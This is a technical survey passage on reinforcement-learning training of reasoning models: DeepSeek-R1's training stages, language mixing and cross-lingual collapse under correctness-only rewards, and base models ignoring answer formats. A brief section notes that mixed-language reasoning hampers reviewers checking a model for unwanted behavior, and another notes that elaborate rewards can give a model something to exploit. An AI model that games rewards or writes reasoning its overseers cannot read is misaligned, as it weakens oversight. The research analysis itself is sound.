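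In January, DeepSeek credited human priors with improving on R1-Zero's performance, but in the later version, it says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of current human priors. That fits the hypothesis that led DeepSeek to leave out SFT, and it makes the cold start look more like a compromise between reasoning ability and usability.

DeepSeek lists 41,000 GPU-hours for training R1 and 101,000 for R1-Zero, plus 5,000 for creating the supervised datasets. These figures don't show whether the cold start made learning faster. R1 depended on examples that R1-Zero generated, so a fair total for R1 has to include at least part of R1-Zero's GPU-hours.

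### What the intermediate versions can tell us

Guo and colleagues tested every version on the same benchmarks. Besides those already mentioned, the table below includes CNMO 2024 (a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students), GPQA Diamond (very difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming).

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold-start SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (second RL) |
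|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

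Dev1 scores 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval and 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek trained both models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the lower AIME score is not evidence that SFT damaged the model's reasoning. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, and a few thousand examples seem to have raised that to 59.0% in Dev1 before it had any RL of its own. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with R1-Zero to the small size of the dataset.

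Dev1 and Dev2 are easier to compare because DeepSeek trained Dev2 from Dev1 with RL. That stage raised the AIME score by 15 points and CNMO by 16, but IFEval by only 0.3, and it lowered Arena-Hard. RL mostly improved the kinds of task it rewarded, and the gain in following instructions had already come with SFT.

Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME without any RL of its own, slightly above R1-Zero and four points above Dev2. DeepSeek trained it on answers from the stage 2 model, keeping only the correct ones. Supervised training on a model's correct answers can therefore match the results of RL on this test, provided that the model producing those answers has already been trained with RL.

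The last stage improved open-ended answers the most. AlpacaEval rose by 25 points and Arena-Hard by 17, while AIME rose by less than 2. Even after all four stages, R1 still scored below DeepSeek-V3, the conventional chat model, on instruction-following (83.3 against 86.1 on IFEval).

R1-Zero stayed ahead of R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8 to 71.5) and CNMO (88.1 to 78.8). Guo and colleagues mark both of R1-Zero's scores as statistically significant. Memorization is unlikely to explain the CNMO result, because that competition took place after the base model's July 2024 knowledge cutoff. The results fit the hypothesis that human-designed reasoning patterns hold a model back.

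They are also what one might expect from a longer RL run with more room for long answers. To isolate the cold start, one would compare R1-Zero with a model that differed only in having gone through cold-start SFT before the same RL. Dev2 comes closest, but it differs in several other ways:

- R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer late in training, while the limit in R1's first RL stage was 32,768.
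- R1-Zero's run used more than twice as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek lists for the whole of R1.
- Only Dev2's reward included language consistency, which lowered programming performance slightly in a separate test.

Whether R1-Zero or Dev2 scores higher on AIME depends on the version of the paper. R1-Zero scored 71.0% in the January version and 77.9% in the later one, compared with 74.0% for Dev2. On GPQA, R1-Zero leads in both versions, since even its January score of 73.3% is higher than those of Dev2 and R1.

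It is even harder to tell from the final model whether the cold start helped. DeepSeek reports no version of R1 that skipped the first stage but went through the other three. Since stage 3 starts again from the base model, the cold start can benefit R1 only through the text of the 600,000 reasoning examples. The cold start may have made that text cleaner and easier to learn from, but R1-Zero's filtered output might have worked nearly as well.

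### A smaller base model benefited more from imitation

DeepSeek also ran a cleaner test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained one copy with RL alone and another with only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

The RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which adds up to over 5 million answers. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which let the policy move far from the base model.

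| Benchmark | RL alone | SFT on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The model trained by imitation scored higher on every benchmark, by 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek concludes that smaller models trained by RL alone may need enormous computing power and may still not match models that imitate a stronger one. It adds that going beyond the best existing models may require stronger base models and more RL, since imitation needs a good model to copy.

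The 47.0% was close to the 50% that DAPO later reached with RL from the same base model, so a poorly run experiment probably doesn't explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't give imitation and RL equal resources, because the supervised examples came from a much larger model that had already been trained with RL, while the RL-trained copy had to find its own solutions.

DeepSeek released its imitation-trained models without an RL stage to show how well imitation worked by itself. It reports that adding RL afterwards brought significant further gains.

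## 2024 to 2026: why models mix languages and what stops them

R1-Zero made language mixing well known in 2025, but chat models had been replying in the wrong language before anyone trained them to reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) called the problem "language confusion" and introduced a benchmark to measure it.

### Measuring language confusion

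The benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in the language the answer should be in. Another 4,500 prompts ask in English for a reply in another language. A program scores the responses in two ways:

- The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. A language-identification program called fastText checks each line of more than four words.
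- The word-level pass rate is the share of responses without a stray foreign word, among those that passed the line test. For languages such as Arabic or Korean, the program looks for English dictionary words. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts.

Under the 2024 test's word pass rate, a response fails if even one word is in the wrong language. *TLPO* (2026) uses the same name for the share of individual words that are in the right language. A 200-word response with one foreign word scores 99.5% on that measure but fails the 2024 test, so scores with the same name are not always comparable.

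Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. These are the average line-level pass rates for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese prompts:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The base versions of Llama did well at staying in the prompt's language because the most likely continuation of a Korean text is more Korean. But a base model may continue a prompt without answering it. The base version of Command R, for instance, often translated the prompt instead.

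The tuned Llama models mostly replied in English. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the models' fine-tuning data had been mostly English, and tested the effect of such data on Command R's base model. SFT on English examples alone lowered the base model's line-level pass rate on prompts in the user's own language from 86.2% to 77.8%. SFT on a dataset with 10% non-English examples raised it to 98.3%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised it to 99.0%.

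SFT can therefore cause or cure language confusion, depending on the languages of the examples. Results from later Llama models support this. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama3-8B often switched to English, while Llama3.1-8B and a multilingually tuned version of Llama3-8B had near-perfect scores.

Switches tend to happen where the model is unsure of the next word. In 15 Chinese responses from Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found nine switches into English. At those points there were 3.6 candidate tokens to sample from on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%. RL needs varied rollouts, and DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's at a temperature of 1, so this kind of training is likely to produce more mixed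 text than everyday use at a lower temperature.

### Why a correctness reward lets mixing spread

A rule that compares the final answer with a reference doesn't check the reasoning before it. GRPO then gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. If a solution switches from Chinese to English halfway through and ends with the right number, the update makes both the switch and the mathematics more likely. R1-Zero's format reward didn't prevent this, because the tags can contain reasoning in any language.

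Suppose a share $m$ of the policy's answers to a prompt mix languages. Let $q_{\text{mix}}$ be the chance that a mixed answer is correct and $q_{\text{mono}}$ the chance for an answer in one language. If we treat mixing as a single option, as with the tagged answer earlier, the expected push towards it (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is

$$m\,(1-m)\,(q_{\text{mix}} - q_{\text{mono}})$$

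If both kinds of answer are correct equally often, RL favors neither on average, although chance can still move the policy either way. If mixed answers succeed slightly more often, their share grows over thousands of updates. If the model never mixes languages, $m$ is zero and RL has no mixed answers to reinforce.

Pretraining determines where $m$ starts. *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek-V3-Base trained mostly on Chinese and English text, which "might be the cause" of R1-Zero's mixing. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. DeepSeek reports no experiment that varied the balance of languages in pretraining and then ran the same RL. It also accounts better for which two languages appear than for why the model alternates between them.

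### A reward for staying in one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a term for language consistency to the reward:

$$r_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the reasoning}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning}}$$

For example, a model might give four answers to a question in Chinese. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the language term can add at most 1 more. All four answers get the same format reward, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

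| Answer | Words in Chinese | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, consistent | 100% | 2.0 | +1.25 |
| Correct, mixed | 70% | 1.7 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, consistent | 100% | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, mixed | 70% | 0.7 | −1.25 |

Training still reinforces the correct but mixed answer, though less than the consistent one, and still discourages the wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese. With a correctness reward alone, both correct answers would get +1 and both wrong ones −1. In the extreme case, a correct answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1.0, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese.

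The term matters most when all the rollouts are correct. If $c_i$ is the consistency score of rollout $i$ and $\bar{c}$ the group's average, the points for correctness cancel:

$$A_i = \frac{(1+c_i)-(1+\bar{c})}{\text{std}(1+c_1,\dots,1+c_G)} = \frac{c_i-\bar{c}}{\text{std}(c_1,\dots,c_G)}$$

When all 16 answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, the model would learn nothing from them without the language term. With it, the update depends only on language. For example, if 15 of 16 correct solutions are entirely in Chinese and the other has 2% English words, that one gets an advantage of −3.9 and the rest get +0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this small lapse count as much as being the only wrong answer in a group.

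DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency declined during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left math scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people find the output more readable.

The starting model in this test had already been through SFT on reasoning examples. Its decline suggests that SFT on clean examples is not enough to keep a model in one language once RL rewards only correctness. But this is one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek does not report training R1 itself without the language term.

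### Does mixing help a model reason?

The loss in programming raises the possibility that switching languages is useful. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue that it can be in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They first counted how often models switched between Chinese and English when given Chinese prompts for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Words or symbols in the other language |
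|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, RL from human feedback | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RL with verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RL with verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, RL from human feedback | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL only | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL in four stages | 27.1% | 0.38% |

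The last column is a share of tokens. With English prompts, none of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of the problems. Almost all the mixing was English appearing in answers to Chinese questions.

In both model families, conventional post-training was associated with less language mixing, while training with verifiable rewards was mostly associated with more. Li and colleagues claim that verifiable rewards cause mixing, but they call this claim preliminary because most of these models also differ in their supervised training.

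Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, contrary to what DeepSeek reported. They suggest that their sampling may be responsible, since they always took the most likely token. The comparison also depends on the measure. R1-Zero wrote about twice as much foreign text as R1 because it stayed in the other language for longer when it did switch.

They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training and tested it on English problems. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At first, mixed answers scored higher than answers in one language (0.44 against 0.28), and the formula above predicts that mixing grows in that case. At step 1,200, however, mixed answers scored lower (0.56 against 0.61). The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each may come from as few as 64 answers.

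Li and colleagues tested whether switching languages improved the answers or was only correlated with better ones. They had QwQ-32B-Preview answer the Chinese version of MATH-500 while blocking it from writing any English words, apart from mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

But on 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model was more accurate when the same restriction kept it to Chinese. Li and colleagues point out that problems of this kind appear mostly in Chinese in the pretraining data, so a model that switches to English is using its weaker language for them.

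Blocking words is also a crude test. A model about to write "undefined" must suddenly find another way to finish its sentence, which could hurt its reasoning even if Chinese works just as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Their data suggest that most individual switches don't affect whether the answer is correct. They compared answers with and without a switch at thousands of positions, including some where the model had switched by itself and some where they had forced it to. In the training data from MATH-500, 88% of the switches left the correctness of the answer unchanged, 7% turned a correct answer into a wrong one and 5% did the reverse.

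The researchers then trained a small network to predict which language switches would help, and used it to block or force them. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the entrance examination, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across different splits of the data. The gains suggest that some switches are useful, but they don't show that a model trained with a correctness reward learns to switch at the right times.

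### When the reasoning moves entirely into English

Some models abandon the user's language instead of mixing it with another. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this cross-lingual collapse. The reasoning moves into the language that dominated pretraining while accuracy rises. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into five languages and trained small models on each translation with GRPO. The table shows some of their GSM8K results.

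| Model and language | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Words in the target language after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Chinese | 25.5% | 59.8% | 0.3% |

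OLMo 2, which trained mostly on English text, collapsed in all five languages. Llama and Qwen did not collapse in Chinese or Japanese, but of the two languages with the least training data, Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. This gives some support to DeepSeek's suggestion that pretraining data cause the problem, but the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the two models collapsed in different languages.

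In its Ukrainian run, Llama shifted to English between roughly steps 100 and 250, as its accuracy rose sharply. The model had occasionally answered in English, and those answers were correct more often. Each correct English answer made English more likely in the next round.

Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When Park and colleagues added more difficult problems, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. SFT on Korean solutions to the same problems kept the share of Korean words on that test at 94.5%, but accuracy reached only 30.9%.

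A test of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 suggests that these models mainly learned to use their existing ability in English, rather than to reason better in the user's language. Before RL, the model could solve 36% of the problems in English but not in Chinese. After RL on Chinese problems, that share fell to 10%, and the model reasoned almost entirely in English.

These results suggest that reasoning in English is more accurate for some models and languages. They provide little evidence about whether switching back and forth helps. A large gain in accuracy is not always a sign of collapse, since Llama improved by 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai.

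All of Park and colleagues' models had already been through instruction tuning or SFT, so cross-lingual collapse is not limited to base models that skip SFT. A supervised stage can start a model in the right language, but RL that rewards only correctness can undo that. The negotiating agents of 2017 similarly drifted away from English when RL rewarded only the deal they reached.

### What stops it

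Park and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama's Ukrainian run. The figures are again for GSM8K.

| Training | Accuracy | Words in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Plus half the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Plus 0.5 points if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discard rollouts that are at least half English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
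| Sampling temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Problems in Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% |

These remedies kept between 49% and 69% of the gain in accuracy, and the lower temperature kept the most. The bonus for mostly Ukrainian answers applied only to answers longer than ten words, because otherwise a very short reply could have earned it.

Lowering the sampling temperature reduces language mixing without any reward for language, probably because RL can't reinforce English solutions that the model rarely samples. But the narrower coverage also makes the model less likely to find unusual solutions worth learning.

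Mistral, a French company, reports another fix in *Magistral* (2025). In early experiments without language constraints, its model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. It also told the model in the system prompt to use the user's language, and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer. According to the company, this nearly eliminated switching while maintaining performance, and the model could then reason in languages outside the translated set.

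A later comparison, *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a larger drop in performance when it applied a bonus of the same size to three small models. It counted an answer to a multilingual mathematics problem as a success only if the answer was correct and the model reasoned in the language of the question. The table gives average success rates for French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Where models often reasoned in another language, it also gives accuracy regardless of language in brackets.

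| Starting model | SFT only | RL for correctness | RL with 0.1 bonus | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15.6% | 0.4% (41.9%) | 24.1% (32.0%) | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.4% | 0.0% (48.1%) | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 0.0% (63.0%) | 55.5% | 63.7% |

On both Qwen3 models, the 0.1 bonus raised language consistency to 99.9%, but accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower than with RL for correctness alone. On the DeepSeek model, the bonus failed completely in Korean, where no answer was both correct and in Korean. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a bonus of 0.1 offsets a loss of only 10 percentage points in accuracy, so a model that is much more accurate in English can still earn more by using English. But this can't fully explain the failure in Korean, because the same model learned to reason in Thai despite a similar loss of accuracy.

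R3S, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, treats poor reasoning in the user's language as something to train. The model practices three tasks:

1. It solves English problems with RL for correctness.
2. It translates problems that it can reliably solve in English. A translation earns a reward if the model can still get the right answer from it.
3. It solves the successfully translated problems in the target language. If every attempt fails, it tries again with the first 200 or so tokens of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint.

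The hint is for groups in which every answer is wrong. With it, the model produced at least one correct answer in about 70% to 80% of these cases. The model gets no hints in the final test.

R3S matched or nearly matched the accuracy of correctness-only RL on the Qwen3 models, while reasoning in the right language almost every time. At least for these models, then, staying in the user's language need not reduce accuracy as much as it usually does. Much of the improvement came from the extra training tasks. Qwen3-1.7B already reached 44.1% when trained on translation and target-language problems without the method's filtering and hints.

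Liu and colleagues judged that the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, also needed a cold start. It wrote the target languages so poorly that they first fine-tuned it on correct answers Qwen3-8B had written in those languages. They skipped this stage for the Qwen3 models. Those models had reasoned in English almost every time before training, but they must have produced some reasoning in the other languages during RL, or the bonus would have had nothing to reinforce.

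None of the three models was a base model, so the comparison can't settle whether base models need SFT. It does show that a cold start by itself does little to keep a model answering in the language of the question. All the RL runs on the DeepSeek model started from the fine-tuned version, yet after RL for correctness only 1.3% of its answers were in that language. Liu and colleagues didn't run RL on that model without the cold start. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger current models.

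### Costs to users and to people checking a model

A correct final answer may be enough for someone who only wants a number, but it is less useful to a student who wants to follow the solution in Thai. Marchisio and colleagues count a response as a failure if it contains even one foreign word, because a single word can make the response hard to understand.

People also read a model's reasoning to find mistakes or signs of unwanted behavior. A reviewer who knows only one of the languages may miss the decisive step. Machine translation can help, but small errors matter in a technical argument. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a translation turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral", removing a condition needed to solve the problem. This version scored higher than the correct one on a standard automatic measure of translation quality, 0.872 to 0.831.

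Park and colleagues suggest letting the model reason in whatever way works best and then write a short explanation in the user's language. This would help users understand an answer, but it is a weaker substitute for readable reasoning when reviewers check the model, because the explanation may leave out the step they need to see.

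## 2025 and 2026: base models that ignore the required format

The reward rule checks only the final answer, so a solution that mixes languages can still earn its reward, but a correct solution in the wrong format often earns nothing because the rule can't find the answer. Researchers who repeated DeepSeek's experiment on smaller open models in 2025 quickly ran into this formatting problem, more with some models than with others.

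### How a correct solution scores zero

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20 and tells the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. Scoring then takes four steps:

1. The model writes until it produces an end-of-text token or reaches the length limit.
2. A parser searches the text for the box.
3. The scoring program compares the contents of the box with the reference answer, 210.
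4. It returns 1 if they match and 0 in every other case, including when there is no box.

A base model may add the numbers correctly, write "so the sum is 210" and stop. The grader finds no box, so it scores the solution 0, the same as one that arrives at 190. If all the other rollouts also score 0, the group gives GRPO no learning signal. If one of them has the right answer in a box, the update makes the unboxed solution less likely, even though its answer is correct.

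Let $f$ be the share of answers in the required format and $c$ the share that are correct. If format and correctness are independent, an answer earns a reward with probability $fc$. A model that solves half the problems but uses the box only 2% of the time is rewarded for 1% of its answers. With eight rollouts per prompt, 92% of its groups would contain no rewarded answers, compared with 0.4% if it always used the box.

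We can treat the box as a single option, as with the tagged answer and language mixing, and do the same for correctness. The expected pushes are

$$\text{towards the box: } f(1-f)\,c \qquad\qquad \text{towards correct solutions: } c(1-c)\,f$$

For this model they are 0.0098 and 0.0050, so early training pushes about twice as hard towards using the box as towards better mathematics. The push towards the box disappears as $f$ approaches 1. A model that starts with poor formatting can therefore raise its score quickly without getting better at mathematics.

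A base model can miss the reward in three ways:

| Failure | What the model writes | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't answer | More exercises, or a longer version of the question | Zero, as it should be |
| It answers in the wrong form | A correct solution without the box or tags | Zero, although the mathematics is right |
| It doesn't stop | A correct solution, then a new question and its solution, up to the length limit | Depends on the parser, which may read the wrong answer or none |

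A prompt that looks like the start of a worked solution helps with the first failure, and a more tolerant parser helps with the second. The third is harder to notice because an increase in average output length can look like longer reasoning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore track the share of outputs that reach the length limit. They call this share the clip ratio, which is unrelated to the clipping in PPO.

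GRPO can make the third failure worse. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO's original loss divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.5 gets a penalty of 0.001 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only about 0.00006 if it has 8,000. Training therefore favors long wrong answers over short ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and it made wrong answers substantially shorter.

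### Qwen models mostly get the form right

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used PPO, no KL penalty and about 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. Unlike DeepSeek, they rewarded only correct answers, with no separate reward for format.

The format still mattered because the scoring program read only the text between two answer tags, so a correct answer outside them received no reward. This could have left the model with no rewards to learn from, but the prompt described the tags and included instructions to use them. To the surprise of Hu and colleagues, the base models usually followed these instructions. The few badly formatted answers soon became rarer, and the researchers concluded that elaborate rewards were unnecessary and might give the model something to exploit.

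The 32-billion-parameter model came out slightly ahead of the one DeepSeek had trained by RL alone from the same base:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's RL-only Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. But each of their steps used 64 answers to each of 128 problems, 16 times as many answers as a DeepSeek step. Their run of about 1,200 steps therefore used nearly 10 million answers, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek's. The experiment shows that a simple recipe works on Qwen, but not that the recipe needs less sampling.

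### Ten base models, one recipe

Zeng and colleagues argued that Qwen2.5 is unrepresentative of base models because it already follows instructions well. They ran GRPO on ten base models from four families, with the same training settings, eight rollouts per prompt and about 8,000 problems for each model. The reward again depended only on correctness.

Stronger models got a chat-style prompt that asked for a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models got only the question, the word "Answer" and "Let's think step by step". In preliminary runs, the chat-style prompt had made weak models produce a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early on, and training became unstable.

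The table shows scores before and after RL for seven of the ten. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks, one of which is GSM8K.

| Base model | Mathematics average | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 13.5 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 16.1 → 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 11.5 → 16.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 17.4 → 23.5 |
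| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 36.7 → 49.5 | 9.6 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 21.3 → 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 24.6 → 31.2 |

All ten models improved, so RL without SFT can also work on models other than Qwen. The models in the first three rows gained between 40 and 54 points on GSM8K's grade-school problems, but only 9 to 20 on the harder MATH-500. Some of the GSM8K gain probably comes from better formatting, because 8,000 problems seem too few to teach a model that much arithmetic.

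The gains on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, were small. The best of these models reached 31.2%, compared with 86.1% for the conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3. RL on mathematics teaches a model to write answers that the mathematics reward can parse, but it teaches much less about following other instructions.

Mistral-7B's scores rose, but its training still showed problems. The clip ratio, the share of responses cut off at the length limit, stayed below 5% for most models but was high for Mistral-7B, and the length of its finished answers fluctuated. Zeng and colleagues read its responses and found gibberish in a mixture of languages. On harder problems, which it rarely solved, its answers grew longer but no more accurate.

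### When a strict format reward backfires

Zeng and colleagues tested a reward of −1 for any answer that broke the required format, such as one without a box. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in the run its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

For example, suppose three of eight rollouts give a correct answer without a box, two give a wrong answer without a box, and three give a wrong answer in a box, which scores 0.

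| Rollouts | Advantage if only correctness counts | Advantage with −1 for a missing box |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, no box | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 wrong, no box | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 wrong, boxed | −0.77 | +1.29 |

With the penalty, training reinforces the wrong answers and discourages the correct ones. Further training would fix this if the model soon wrote some correct answers in boxes, since those would score highest, but a weak model may stop producing correct solutions before that happens.

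This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which made few formatting errors to penalize. Zeng and colleagues suggest that rigid rules limit exploration in general. They advise requiring only that the answer can be checked, which in practice means using a simple prompt and a parser that accepts an answer in more than one form.

DeepSeek's format reward for R1-Zero did not cause a similar collapse. DeepSeek gave correct answers and correct format equal weight, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was a far stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B.

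Zeng and colleagues also tested SFT as a remedy. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, for different numbers of steps with 512 examples per step, then ran the same RL on every version.

| SFT steps before RL | Mathematics average after RL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 |

Ten steps of SFT lowered the final score only slightly, but more steps lowered it considerably. An experiment with about 15,000 short mathematics solutions led to a similar conclusion. The SFT models started RL with higher accuracy than models that skipped SFT, but they stopped improving at a lower accuracy. They also checked their work and considered alternatives less often.

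These results are a good argument against long SFT on short answers before RL for reasoning. They are weaker evidence about whether SFT fixes bad formatting, because Mistral-Small-24B hardly needed that help. It could handle the chat-style prompt and already solved 78.6% of GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test SFT on long worked examples like those DeepSeek used for R1, and they suggest such examples might preserve exploration better.

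### The same model under three templates

Liu and colleagues tested how much a base model's behavior depends on the template around the question. They compared DeepSeek's R1 template, a chat-style template from Qwen, and no template, using six base models and 500 questions from the MATH dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text.

Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. Of all the models, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when given only the question, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered 100% of the questions with no template.

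Templates also changed how many problems the Qwen models solved. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks before any RL:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model solved 69% of MATH-500 when given only the question and 0% when the R1 template was added. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the 0% score does not measure its mathematical ability.

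Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with RL under each template. Given suitable training questions, all three versions ended at about 40%. This was a gain of 32 points with the R1 template but only 7 with the bare question. Roughly 25 of the 32 points therefore come from recovering an ability that the R1 template had suppressed.

The results with different training questions support the same conclusion. With Qwen's own template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, which nearly doubled the score even though its problems are much easier than those in the tests. With the R1 template, the model needed a broad and difficult set of questions, and narrow sets left it with a lower score. RL mostly has to make existing good behavior more frequent when the template fits the model, and it has more to rebuild when the template doesn't fit.

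### How much of the gain is only formatting?

Early accuracy gains in zero-style training are hard to interpret when the base model ignores the required format. If a model solves 40% of a benchmark's problems but the parser can't read half of its correct answers, it scores 20%. RL can double that score just by fixing the format, and comparing accuracy before and after training can't distinguish this gain from better reasoning.

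One control is to sample many answers per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them is correct. Formatting errors then matter less, because the model has many chances to use the right format. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and formats 20% of its answers correctly. Its chance of scoring is 2% on a single attempt, but its chance of scoring at least once in 128 attempts is 92%.

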